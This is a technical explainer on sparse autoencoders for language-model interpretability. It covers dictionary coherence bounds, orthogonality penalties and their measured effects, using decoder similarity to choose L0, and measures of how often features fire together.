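To see why the theorem holds, suppose two different codes with at most $k$ active features each give the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. The other directions, at most $2k-1$ of them, must cancel the one with the largest coefficient. Each has a coefficient no larger than that one, and at most a fraction $\mu$ of its length lies along the direction to be cancelled. Together they can cancel at most a fraction $(2k-1)\mu$ of it, so cancellation is impossible if $(2k-1)\mu<1$. Rearranging this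 inequality gives the theorem's condition. Miller and colleagues prove the same result using the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosines.

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is a worst-case condition, because the theorem has to hold for every possible set of active features, including sets that never occur. The theorem also assumes that we know the dictionary and that the activation vector is a sparse sum of dictionary directions, with no noise or reconstruction error.

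An SAE also has to find the code, usually in a single pass through its encoder. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an early top-k autoencoder that uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. They proved that keeping the $k$ largest dot products selects the correct features if $k\mu\le z_k/(2z_1)$, where $z_1$ is the strongest true activation and $z_k$ the weakest. This condition becomes much stricter when the weakest activation is much smaller than the strongest. They also argue that a well-trained autoencoder must have learned a sufficiently incoherent dictionary, since its encoder succeeds. This doesn't follow, because low coherence is sufficient for the encoder to succeed but not necessary.

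### How much a real dictionary can guarantee

Miller and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations and allowed 20 active features at a time. The figures below are calculated from the formulas using these sizes and are not published results.

The *Welch bound* gives the lowest mutual coherence that $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions could have when $n$ is larger than $m$:

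$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

Shi and colleagues derive the lower bound on μ from the $n \times n$ matrix of all cosines. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, but at most $m$ of them can be nonzero. The sum of their squares equals the sum of all squared cosines and is smallest, at $n^2/m$, when the $m$ eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the $n$ diagonal entries and dividing by the number of other entries, $n(n-1)$, gives a minimum mean squared coherence of $(n-m)/(m(n-1))$. The largest of these off-diagonal squared cosines is at least their mean, so μ is at least the square root of this minimum. When directions far outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to $1/\sqrt{m}$, as the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) notes. A dictionary reaches the bound only if every pair has the same absolute cosine and the directions cover the space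 evenly.

For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{63{,}232}{2{,}304\times 65{,}535}}\approx 0.0205$$

The uniqueness condition is then $k<24.9$. Even an ideal dictionary, if one exists at this size, would guarantee unique codes only up to 24 active features. L0 in SAEBench usually ranges from 20 to 200, so the guarantee covers only the low end of that range. To guarantee unique codes with 100 active features, μ would have to be below 1/199, or about 0.005, a quarter of the lowest possible value.

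Real dictionaries are not ideal, and a single pair of feature directions with a cosine of 0.7 lowers the limit to $(1+1/0.7)/2\approx 1.2$. The theorem then covers only codes with one active feature, even if the other two billion pairs have cosines near zero.

Makhzani and Frey's condition for a one-pass encoder is no less strict. At the ideal value of μ, it allows 24 features if all are equally active, but only two if the strongest is ten times as active as the weakest.

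### Why the guarantee is so pessimistic

A dictionary that fails the test may still have unique codes, partly because μ describes the whole dictionary by its worst pair. Suppose one pair had a cosine of 0.7 and all the others stayed at 0.0205. If we treated the bad pair separately, the squared length of a combination of $2k$ directions whose squared coefficients add up to one would be at least $1-0.68-0.0205(2k-1)$. This is positive up to $k=8$, so codes would still be unique up to at least eight active features.

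The exact condition for uniqueness depends on linear independence rather than cosines. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that if every set of up to $2k$ decoder directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others, then every code with $k$ active features is the unique sparsest one. Random directions almost surely satisfy this condition as long as $2k$ does not exceed the number of dimensions. In 2,304 dimensions, a random dictionary therefore has unique codes up to 1,152 active features, many times more than the coherence theorem can guarantee for any dictionary of this size.

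But linear independence is of little use when reconstruction is imperfect. Two directions with a cosine of 0.99 are linearly independent, yet replacing one with the other changes the vector by only 14% of its length. The fully trained SAE that Korznikov and colleagues tested on the same model left 15% of the variance unexplained, or a typical error of about 39% of the vector's distance from the mean. An error of that size can easily hide which of the two features was present. The best argument for low coherence is therefore that it keeps different codes distinguishable despite reconstruction errors.

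The *restricted isometry property* describes this separation more accurately than μ. It requires that, for every code $\mathbf{z}$ with at most $k$ active features,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\|\mathbf{z}\|^2\le\|W_d\mathbf{z}\|^2\le(1+\varepsilon)\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$$

where $W_d$ is the matrix of decoder directions and ε is small. In other words, any few directions must combine almost as if they were perpendicular. Shi and colleagues explain that arguments from coherence alone can cover only about $\sqrt{m}$ active features, whereas restricted isometry can cover a number nearly proportional to $m$. However, checking it means examining every set of $k$ directions, which is impossible for a dictionary of realistic size.

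Many sets of features are never active together on real inputs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out that a dictionary can contain closely aligned directions without much harm if they are not active together. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with images of handwritten digits. Their SAE picks the direction that best matches the image, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats this on what remains, rather than choosing all the active features in one pass. It learned a more coherent dictionary than four standard SAEs, but the directions it selected for each image were less coherent than theirs.

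Costa's team measured this with *cumulative coherence*, the largest sum of absolute cosines between one direction and any $r$ others. In the earlier three-direction example, the value for $r=2$ is 0.8 for dictionary A and 1.2 for dictionary B, so A is better by this measure, though not by mutual coherence. Cumulative coherence reflects how several moderate similarities add up, but when computed over the whole dictionary, it still doesn't account for which features are active together.

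### Random directions score very well

Random directions also have low coherence, so low coherence does not show that a dictionary's directions stand for concepts. The cosine of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions is roughly normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}=1/48$, or about 0.021. Among the 2.1 billion pairs in a dictionary of 65,536 random directions, the largest absolute cosine should be about 0.13, or 6.2 standard deviations from zero.

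The table compares this random dictionary with an ideal one, in which every pair of directions has the same absolute cosine, and a deliberately redundant one, in which 32,768 random directions each appear twice. These figures are also calculated, and those for random directions are approximate.

| Measure | Ideal | Random | Random, every direction twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual coherence | 0.0205 | 0.13 | 1 |
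| Mean squared coherence | 0.000419 | 0.000434 | 0.000449 |
| Mean maximum cosine similarity | 0.0205 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Share of pairs above 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.0015% |

The random dictionary's mean squared coherence is within 4% of the lowest possible value, although its directions are meaningless. A learned dictionary may therefore have low coherence because its directions represent well-separated concepts, or because they stayed close to their random starting points.

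The last column shows that mean squared coherence is also a poor measure of redundancy. Duplicating every direction wastes half the dictionary but raises the average by only about 3.5%, because the 32,768 identical pairs are a tiny fraction of all pairs. The share of pairs above a threshold has the same weakness unless we compare it with the largest share that duplication could produce. Mean maximum cosine similarity rises to 1, which makes it the better average for finding features that have a near-copy. Mutual coherence also rises to 1, but a single duplicated direction would be enough to cause that.

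### Stable codes

The best recent evidence that coherence matters comes from work on *identifiability*, meaning whether the data determine the solution. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs would give almost the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the features.

A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee that the same features will activate for a given input. For example, a dictionary can contain two perpendicular directions and two others that lie between them in the same plane. Either pair can produce every vector in the plane, so two encoders can use this dictionary and reconstruct equally well while activating different features.

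To avoid this problem, they require the restricted isometry property only for sets made up of the features active on either of two inputs from the data. They prove that if two SAEs both satisfy this weaker requirement and reconstruct well, and if the data contain enough different combinations of features and activations, then their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, with the difference shrinking to zero as the reconstruction error does. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues checked the proof by computer, found that one assumption about the variety of the data was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

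Their practical measure selects the features that respond most strongly to an input, twice as many as the SAE will keep active. It sums each selected feature's squared cosines with the others, then averages these sums. The result is the mean squared coherence among features likely to compete for the same input, multiplied by the number of competitors. They trained SAEs with 4,096 directions and 40 active features on two models with 768-dimensional activations: Pythia-160M, a small language model, and DINOv2, an image model. They added a penalty on this measure during training. Both versions in the table allow negative activations. After the features of the two dictionaries are matched, overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

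| Measure | Pythia, no penalty | Pythia, penalty | DINOv2, no penalty | DINOv2, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence among competing features | 0.183 | 0.114 | 0.159 | 0.130 |
| Cosine between matched directions in two runs | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.862 | 0.846 |
| Overlap of active features, separate solver | 0.398 | 0.472 | 0.374 | 0.386 |
| Overlap of active features, SAE's own encoder | 0.631 | 0.526 | 0.524 | 0.585 |

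The separate solver ignores the SAE's encoder and searches the learned dictionary step by step for a good sparse code. With the penalty, its codes agreed more closely between runs, even though the dictionaries agreed slightly less. This supports the theory that lower coherence makes the code easier to determine, though the gain on DINOv2 is small. The SAE's own encoder became more consistent on DINOv2 but less consistent on Pythia. Lower coherence can therefore make a good sparse code easier to determine without making the encoder better at finding it.

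80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 79/768, or 0.103, on the coherence measure. The penalty moved the Pythia dictionary's coherence most of the way to that value.

### Unique codes do not imply correct directions

Shi and colleagues stress that finding the code for a known dictionary and finding the dictionary itself are separate problems. Suppose we applied the same rotation to every direction in a dictionary of the model's true underlying features. The cosines between directions would stay the same, and so would every measure of coherence and every guarantee of uniqueness, but the directions would no longer be the ones the model uses. No statistic that depends only on the angles between decoder directions can detect this.

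Reconstruction error can distinguish the learned directions from rotated ones, because the rotated directions would usually need many more active features to describe the same activations. For the same reason, the frozen random decoders of Korznikov and colleagues reconstructed much less well than trained ones, despite their low coherence. A low coherence score is therefore weak evidence of good features unless the SAE also reconstructs well with few active features.

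Coherence alone is weak evidence that a dictionary is correct, as Nelson and colleagues' experiment on artificial data shows. They built each data point from 40 of 4,096 random directions, with positive or negative weights. Standard top-k SAEs scored 0.098 on the measure of coherence among competing features, but matched directions from two runs had an average cosine of only 0.61. SAEs with negative activations, the penalty and a more powerful encoder had a similar coherence score, 0.102, but their matched directions had an average cosine of 0.999. The standard SAEs were at a disadvantage because they could not represent negative weights with a single feature. Even so, two dictionaries that disagree this much cannot both be right, and the coherence scores barely distinguished the two kinds of SAE. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that their SAEs have recovered the true concepts, even when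 runs agree.

High coherence doesn't prove that the learned directions are wrong. Costa and colleagues note that the concepts underlying natural data may be highly coherent, in which case an accurate dictionary would be too. For example, a model might represent "coffee" and "espresso" by similar directions because it treats them similarly. Pushing the learned directions apart would then make them less accurate.

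## What happens to features when training changes dictionary coherence

Several research groups have trained SAEs in ways that raise or lower dictionary coherence and then measured what else changed. Because a penalty on similar directions will almost certainly make them less similar, the informative results are on measures the penalty does not target, such as whether features become easier to interpret or whether changing a feature has the intended effect on the model.

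### Penalising every pair of directions

Miller and colleagues started from an existing top-k SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the one with 65,536 directions, and trained it further on school maths problems. They added a penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\ell(\mathbf{x})=\frac{\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|_2}{\|\mathbf{x}\|_2}+\lambda\sum_{i<j}(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)^2$$

For directions of length one, the sum is the mean squared coherence times the number of pairs. Computing it over all two billion pairs at every step would be too slow, so the researchers used 1,024 randomly drawn features per step. They trained four SAEs, with λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. They then froze each decoder, inserted the SAE halfway through the language model so that all information had to pass through it, and retrained part of the model around it.

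They expected lower coherence to make interventions cleaner because of their bound, mentioned earlier, on the gap between the intended output and the actual one. Suppose $K$ features are active at random, with independent activations that average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and we raise one feature by $\delta$. The squared gap, averaged over features, is then at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|A\|^2\,(n-1)\,\bar{\mu}\,(K\sigma^2+\delta^2)$$

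Here $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean squared coherence and $\|A\|$ is the largest factor by which the map from features to output scores can stretch a vector. The $\delta^2$ term comes from the intervention, and the $K\sigma^2$ term comes from interference among the active features, which occurs even without an intervention. Halving the coherence halves the bound.

However, random directions come within 4% of the lowest possible mean squared coherence, so a penalty can at best lower the bound to about its value for random directions. The bound was also loose in the researchers' own small example, which had 12 directions in eight dimensions, although the gap shrank as coherence fell.

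One experiment tested interventions using 12 learned features that each stand for a man's first name, such as Mike or Jason, and 30 maths problems about a man or boy. Whenever the feature for the name in the problem fired, it was switched off and the feature for another name was set to 200. Ideally, the model would then solve the same problem about a different person. Across 3,960 combinations of names and problems, the new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, and the rate rose with each increase in the penalty's strength, λ. The old name almost never appeared with any of the four SAEs, and accuracy on the maths did not change significantly.

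Other measures of side effects were less consistent. For example, the share of the original answer's tokens that survived the swap in the same order was 0.763 without the penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, and 0.773 with the strongest. By this measure, lower coherence did not steadily reduce side effects, since the weaker penalties made them worse. The main result also held in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, where the new name again appeared significantly more often under stronger penalties. When the researchers swapped animals instead of names, the new animal appeared about as often with the strongest penalty as without it (93.4% versus 90.6%).

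The features did not become measurably easier to interpret. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature and then tried to pick which of five passages the explanation fitted best. It was right 37% to 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the differences between penalties were not significant. With 300 explanations, sampling error is about six percentage points either way, so this test could have missed a modest gain or loss.

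It is also unclear how much of the gain in swaps comes from lower coherence. With the strongest penalty, the SAE used only about two-thirds as many features as it did with no penalty, and using fewer features might reduce interference by itself. Each of the four language models had also learned to work with its own dictionary. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use a less coherent dictionary in a way that makes swaps more reliable, but not that such a dictionary describes the original Gemma better.

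Miller's bound assumes that the model reads features with their decoder directions, but an SAE reads them with its encoder. Raising feature $j$ therefore shifts the reading of feature $i$ by an amount that depends on the dot product of $i$'s encoder direction with $j$'s decoder direction. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a penalty on that product for the upper level of a two-level SAE, intended to stop the SAE from learning several features for the same concept, such as "dog". The researchers noticed that it also greatly reduced the number of features that never fire, whereas Miller's penalty on decoder directions left more features unused. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that all orthogonality penalties have the same side effects.

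### Penalising the closest neighbours

Because Miller's team sampled so few features at a time, the penalty compared any given pair of directions only about once in 4,096 steps. A penalty aimed at near-duplicates can be more selective. OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues proposed in 2025, penalises each direction's cosine with its closest neighbour. To save time, it searches for that neighbour only within a random block of the dictionary. With blocks of 8,192 features and a penalty every fifth step, it would compare two near-duplicates in a dictionary of 65,536 about once in 40 steps.

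Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, compared OrtSAE with a design of their own that also takes the features' activations into account. Their penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i^2\left(\|\mathbf{z}_i\|_2+\|\mathbf{z}_{j(i)}\|_2\right)$$

where $j(i)$ is the feature whose decoder direction is closest to feature $i$'s, $\rho_i$ is the cosine between the two (or zero if it is negative), and $\mathbf{z}_i$ lists feature $i$'s activations over a batch of inputs.

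Suppose a batch contains eight inputs about coffee. If one feature fires on all eight with an activation of 1, its list of activations has length $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.83$. If two similar features fire on four inputs each, also with an activation of 1, their lists each have length 2, and the sum is 4. The penalty is therefore lower for a single coffee feature. An L1 penalty would be 8 in both cases.

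Jin and colleagues describe their method as penalising the co-activation of similar features, but the lengths in the formula penalise similar features for taking turns. If both coffee features fired on all eight inputs at half strength, the lengths would again add up to 2.83, the same as for a single feature. Only the factor $\rho_i^2$, which pushes the directions apart, and the limit on L0 discourage duplicates that fire together.

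Both designs are meant to keep an SAE from learning features that are combinations of simpler ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the decoder directions of another. They found that a large SAE's features often break down into combinations of a smaller SAE's features. For example, an SAE might have a "red triangle" feature whose direction lies halfway between those for "red" and "triangle". If those two directions are perpendicular, the feature's cosine with each is 0.71.

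Jin's team measures such *composition* by the mean maximum cosine similarity. This number is high when many features are combinations of others, but also when they are duplicates or stand for related concepts. More importantly, OrtSAE penalises nearly the same quantity, and the new design penalises a weighted version of it, so a lower score shows that the penalty worked but is not independent evidence of better features.

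The table gives averages over five training runs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. All four designs use the BatchTopK rule, with 65,536 features and an L0 of 100. Output fidelity measures how closely the model's predictions match the originals when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Design | Composition | Absorption | Interpretability | Output fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
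| BatchTopK | 0.333 | 0.191 | 0.931 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.099 | 0.066 | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.187 | 0.036 | 0.931 | 0.960 |

Both penalties reduce composition almost to the level of a random dictionary of this size, about 0.09. When Jin and colleagues doubled the strength of their penalty, composition fell below the random level, to 0.078, and fidelity began to decline.

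Absorption is a better test because neither penalty measures it directly. It occurs when a general feature fails to fire on cases that a more specific feature fires on instead, as when a feature for words beginning with S does not fire on "short". Both penalties cut absorption by more than half, and the difference between OrtSAE and C²R is within the margin of error.

There are also ways to reduce absorption other than lowering coherence. Matryoshka SAEs, which have no penalty on cosines, are nearly twice as coherent as C²R by the composition measure but have only about half its absorption. Jin and colleagues leave Matryoshka SAEs out of some comparisons because they reconstruct less well. The difference in reconstruction is small in the table, and in a single run on layer 20 both designs had a fidelity of 0.973. The Matryoshka SAE still had slightly less absorption in that run (0.021 versus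 0.026).

The two measures diverge even more clearly in a variant of C²R that applies the penalty to all pairs instead of only the closest neighbours. Composition rose to 0.57, well above the unpenalised SAE, yet absorption fell to 0.026, less than half that of the standard version. Fidelity dropped from 0.963 to 0.944. Since absorption fell here even as the directions became much more similar, the penalty's pressure on activations may matter more for reducing absorption than the angles between directions.

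The activation part of the penalty would not remove absorption completely either. Let α be the share of the general feature's activity that the specific feature has taken over. Jin and colleagues derive that the penalty pushes α down only while

$$\alpha\ge\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}}$$

where $A$ is the general feature's total squared activation on inputs without the specific concept, and $B$ is the total squared activation that the specific concept adds on the others. They found a median $A/B$ of about 82, which gives a threshold of 0.10. For a typical pair, the penalty alone would therefore settle at about 10% absorption instead of zero. The condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs that they checked.

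None of these designs changed interpretability by more than the margin of error. The highest interpretability score in the study, 0.987, came from another altered version of C²R, which did not use the cosines and had by far the worst fidelity, 0.844. This is another reason not to rely on the interpretability score alone.

Results on interventions were mixed. One test measured how well removing selected features stopped a classifier from relying on a misleading correlation. OrtSAE scored 0.086 and C²R 0.105, compared with 0.035 for plain BatchTopK, but the more coherent Matryoshka SAE did best with 0.117. In causal editing, C²R did about as well as plain BatchTopK.

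### Using coherence to choose L0

The most useful application of dictionary coherence so far is choosing an SAE's L0, which involves no training penalty. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with different values of L0 and used the similarity of their decoder directions to judge which value was right. They argue that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE with a different L0 learns the wrong features, whereas researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accurate reconstruction.

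One experiment used artificial data with five perpendicular underlying features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but was trained with an L0 of 1.8, and its directions for the other four features each picked up a component of the first. When the first feature tended *not* to occur with the others, these extra components were negative. In a real model, the direction learned for French poetry might similarly contain a small negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature.

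A simplified calculation shows why this happens. Suppose coffee and milk are underlying features, each present in 40% of inputs with a strength of 1, and the SAE has room to represent coffee but not milk. Milk is present in 60% of inputs with coffee and 27% of those without. If the SAE's coffee feature represents only coffee, the best the SAE can do for milk is add a constant 0.4 to every reconstruction, which gives an average squared error of 0.24. If the coffee feature also adds 0.33 of milk and the constant drops to 0.27, the SAE reconstructs milk as 0.60 when coffee is present and 0.27 when it isn't, and the error falls to 0.21. If milk were rarer with coffee than without it, the best amount of milk for the coffee feature to add would be negative.

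This mixing lowers the error, so training favours it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, because some small step towards mixed features always reduces it. In a larger artificial example, with 50 underlying features and a true L0 of 11, they trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0, so comparing the two by sparsity and reconstruction would favour the wrong one.

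An L0 that is too high also mixes features, although the SAE still learns many of them correctly. An L0 that is too low affects every feature, and the errors can persist after L0 is raised. When L0 started at 20 and was gradually lowered to 11 during training, the SAE learned the correct features. When it started at 2 and was raised to 11, many features remained wrong.

Their proxy for the correct L0 is the average absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions:

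$$c_{\mathrm{dec}}=\binom{n}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)|$$

Mixing raises this average because adding the same component to several directions makes them more similar. Suppose the five-feature SAE learned the shared feature correctly but added a third of it to each of the other four. Those four would each have a cosine of about 0.32 with the shared feature and 0.10 with one another, so $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ would rise from 0 to about 0.19. Negative components would give the same result because the formula uses absolute values. An average over all pairs suits this problem because mixing affects so many pairs at once, though it is a poor way to find a few duplicates.

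In the example with 50 features, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value. The true L0 is unknown for SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, but $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest roughly at the L0 where these SAEs did best at sparse probing. On layer 12 of Gemma, it matched the results of probes that used one feature better than those of probes that used 16. A related measure, based on how strongly activations project onto decoder directions, suggested an L0 of 200 to 250 for that layer.

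Most public SAEs the researchers surveyed had an L0 below 100. Miller's team used an L0 of 20 on the next layer of the same model, and Jin's team used 60 to 120 on layer 12. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, the orthogonality penalties in those studies may have addressed an effect of low L0 rather than the cause. Neither study tried an L0 of 200, so we can't tell whether the penalties would still have helped at that level.

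The evidence for the proxy is much stronger on artificial data than on real models. In the main artificial examples, the underlying features are perpendicular, so the correct dictionary has a $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ of exactly zero, the lowest possible score. Real underlying features may not be so well separated. The evidence from real models depends on sparse probing, where Korznikov's SAEs with frozen random decoders sometimes scored close to fully trained ones. A real model may also have no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750 on layer 12, the projections suggested that some features had become cleaner while others had become more mixed.

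The proxy requires training a separate SAE for each candidate L0, and it is only useful for comparing SAEs that differ in little besides L0. An orthogonality penalty would make it much less informative, because the cosines could then be low even if the features were mixed. Using the projection measure to adjust L0 automatically during training worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on real models.

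### Keeping similar directions

Penalizing similarity is based on the assumption that the right directions are far apart. If they are close together, as those for "coffee" and "espresso" may be, the SAE needs another way to distinguish them. Standard SAEs may do this badly. *Feature Starvation* (2026) reports that they lost over 95% of their features when the true directions were highly coherent.

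The matching-pursuit SAE, the design in Costa and colleagues' experiment that chooses features one at a time, changes the encoder instead. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes, each step updates what remains of the activation vector, called the residual $\mathbf{r}$, using the best-matching direction $\mathbf{d}$:

$$\mathbf{r}\leftarrow\mathbf{r}-(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r})\,\mathbf{d}$$

Matching pursuit selects one feature at each step and subtracts its contribution from the input before selecting the next, so at most $T$ features are active after $T$ steps. Suppose the directions for coffee and espresso have a cosine of 0.9, and the input is exactly the coffee direction. An encoder that compares the input with both directions at once gets scores of 1 and 0.9, so if it keeps the top two, espresso will probably fire as well. Matching pursuit selects coffee first, and the subtraction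 leaves nothing for espresso to match. The two features can therefore have similar directions without both firing on the same input.

After the subtraction, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, but not necessarily to earlier ones. In practice, the researchers found that it was often nearly perpendicular to all of them. They designed the method for concepts that form a hierarchy. It should keep a general concept such as "drink" separate from more specific ones but let the specific ones resemble one another. The drawback is that the encoder has to search the dictionary at every step instead of once.

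In Costa and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, the matching-pursuit dictionary was more coherent than the others, but the directions chosen for each image were less coherent. This suggests that similarity among features active together matters more than similarity across the whole dictionary. That would explain why forcing all directions apart has brought limited benefits. It has made swaps in retrained models more reliable and reduced absorption, but with no measured gain in interpretability. Low coherence is more informative when nobody has trained for it, because the L0 at which coherence is lowest can then show where an SAE has stopped mixing correlated features.

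## Co-activation overlap: how often features fire together

The results for matching pursuit suggest that similar directions do the most harm when both features are active on the same input. Co-activation overlap measures how often this happens, which dictionary coherence does not. It compares the sets of inputs on which two learned features fire and ignores their directions. Researchers usually take low overlap as evidence that features specialise, and high overlap as evidence that one of them is redundant. But a feature can also overlap less with others because it has stopped detecting part of its own concept, and two features can overlap a lot because together they express a meaning that neither expresses alone.

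### Three measures from one table

Suppose we run 10,000 tokens through a model and record when its coffee and espresso features fire. The counts are invented.

| | Espresso fires | Espresso does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee fires | $a=30$ | $b=70$ | 100 |
| Coffee does not fire | $c=10$ | $d=9{,}890$ | 9,900 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

- *Jaccard overlap* is the number of inputs on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does: $a/(a+b+c)$. Here it is 30/110, or 0.27.
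- *Conditional firing probability* is the share of one feature's inputs on which the other also fires. The coffee feature fires on $a/(a+c)=75\%$ of the espresso feature's inputs, while the espresso feature fires on only $a/(a+b)=30\%$ of the coffee feature's.
- The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here it is 0.47. It is 1 when the features always fire together, 0 when they fire independently, and negative when they fire together less often than they would by chance.

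Jaccard overlap leaves out $d$, the inputs on which neither feature fires. This makes sense for features that rarely fire, since the coffee and espresso features match on 99.2% of tokens mainly because both are off. Of the three, only conditional probability depends on direction, so only it can show that one feature fires mostly on inputs where the other also fires.

All three scores depend on how strongly a feature must activate to count as firing. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, who studied co-firing features in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 Small, used a threshold of 1.5 rather than the minimum of zero to reduce noise. Raising the threshold can increase or decrease the scores. In the second row below, the higher threshold removes 20 weak espresso activations from the shared tokens. In the third, it removes 60 weak coffee activations from tokens the two features do not share.

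| Threshold | Jaccard | Coffee given espresso | Espresso given coffee | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Higher, removing shared activations | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Higher, removing unshared activations | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A larger sample makes these scores more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower them. The 75% above comes from only 40 espresso tokens, so its standard error is about seven percentage points. Rare features are a bigger problem. If two features have each fired five times, a single shared input gives them a Jaccard overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. A large dictionary has billions of feature pairs, so chance will produce many such scores unless we only compare features that have fired some minimum number of times.

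### How much overlap chance produces

If two features fire independently, with firing rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, they fire together on a fraction $p_ip_j$ of inputs. Their expected Jaccard overlap in a large sample is then

$$J_0=\frac{p_ip_j}{p_i+p_j-p_ip_j}$$

Two independent features that each fire on half of all inputs have an overlap of 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. Two that each fire once in a thousand inputs have an overlap of about 0.0005. A score of 0.1 would be well below chance for the first pair and about 200 times chance for the second. Very common features can overlap almost completely by chance. For example, the feature that Ronge and colleagues found firing on 97% of tokens would have an overlap of 0.94 with any independent feature that was equally common.

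We should therefore compare a raw overlap score with a *rate-matched null*, the overlap expected from two unrelated features with the same firing rates. The formula for $J_0$ gives the average overlap under this null. To measure how much the overlap varies around that average by chance, we can shuffle one feature's firing record across the inputs many times and recompute the overlap each time. Phi already accounts for the average, since it is zero under independence.

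Firing rates also limit how high the scores can go. Jaccard overlap cannot exceed the smaller rate divided by the larger, and it reaches that limit when the rarer feature fires only on inputs where the more common one does. For coffee and espresso, the expected overlap is 0.003 and the limit is 0.40, so the observed 0.27 is high for this pair. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* uses a rule of thumb that flags related features whose overlap is above one half. Because of the limit, this rule can never flag a pair in which one feature fires more than twice as often as the other, even if the rarer feature never fires without the more common one.

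### Summaries for a whole dictionary

Researchers summarise co-firing across a dictionary with the matrix $Z^\top Z$, where $Z$ contains the activations, with one row for each of $N$ inputs and one column for each of $n$ features. The entry for two features is the sum of the products of their activations over all inputs. If activations cannot be negative, this entry is zero when the two features never fire together and positive otherwise.

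Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, define the *connectivity* of a dictionary as

$$1-\frac{1}{n^2}\|Z^\top Z\|_0$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the nonzero entries. Their text interprets high connectivity as a wide range of concept combinations. The formula gives the reverse: a score near 1 means that almost no pairs ever fire together. Anyone comparing published values should check which version the code computes.

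As defined, connectivity is very sensitive to sample size, because one shared input among millions is enough to make an entry nonzero. If a dictionary's features fire independently, each on one input in a thousand, about 90% of pairs will never have fired together after 100,000 inputs. That share falls to 37% after a million inputs and close to zero after ten million, even though the features have not changed. Raising the activation threshold has the opposite effect, because it can only remove co-firings. Features that never fire also increase the share of pairs with no co-firings. Two connectivity scores are comparable only if they come from equally large samples, with the same threshold and similar firing rates.

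The *effective rank* of $Z^\top Z$ measures how many independent patterns of firing there are. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the matrix's eigenvalues, divided by their sum so that they add up to one, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

Suppose a dictionary has four features and we scale each column of $Z$ to length one. If no two features ever fire together, the four eigenvalues are equal and the effective rank is 4. The effective rank is 2 if the features form two pairs whose members always fire together with equal activations, and 1 if all four features always fire together in this way. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) applies the same formula to the decoder directions, which gives an unrelated number, so "effective rank" in a results table may describe either a dictionary's geometry or how its features fire together.

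Dhimoïla and colleagues scale the columns of the matrix, whereas *From Flat to Hierarchical* defines the matrix directly from the activations. Without scaling, a feature that fires often or strongly dominates the result. Two features that never fire together should have an effective rank of 2, but if one fires 100 times as often as the other at the same strength, the unscaled effective rank is only 1.06.

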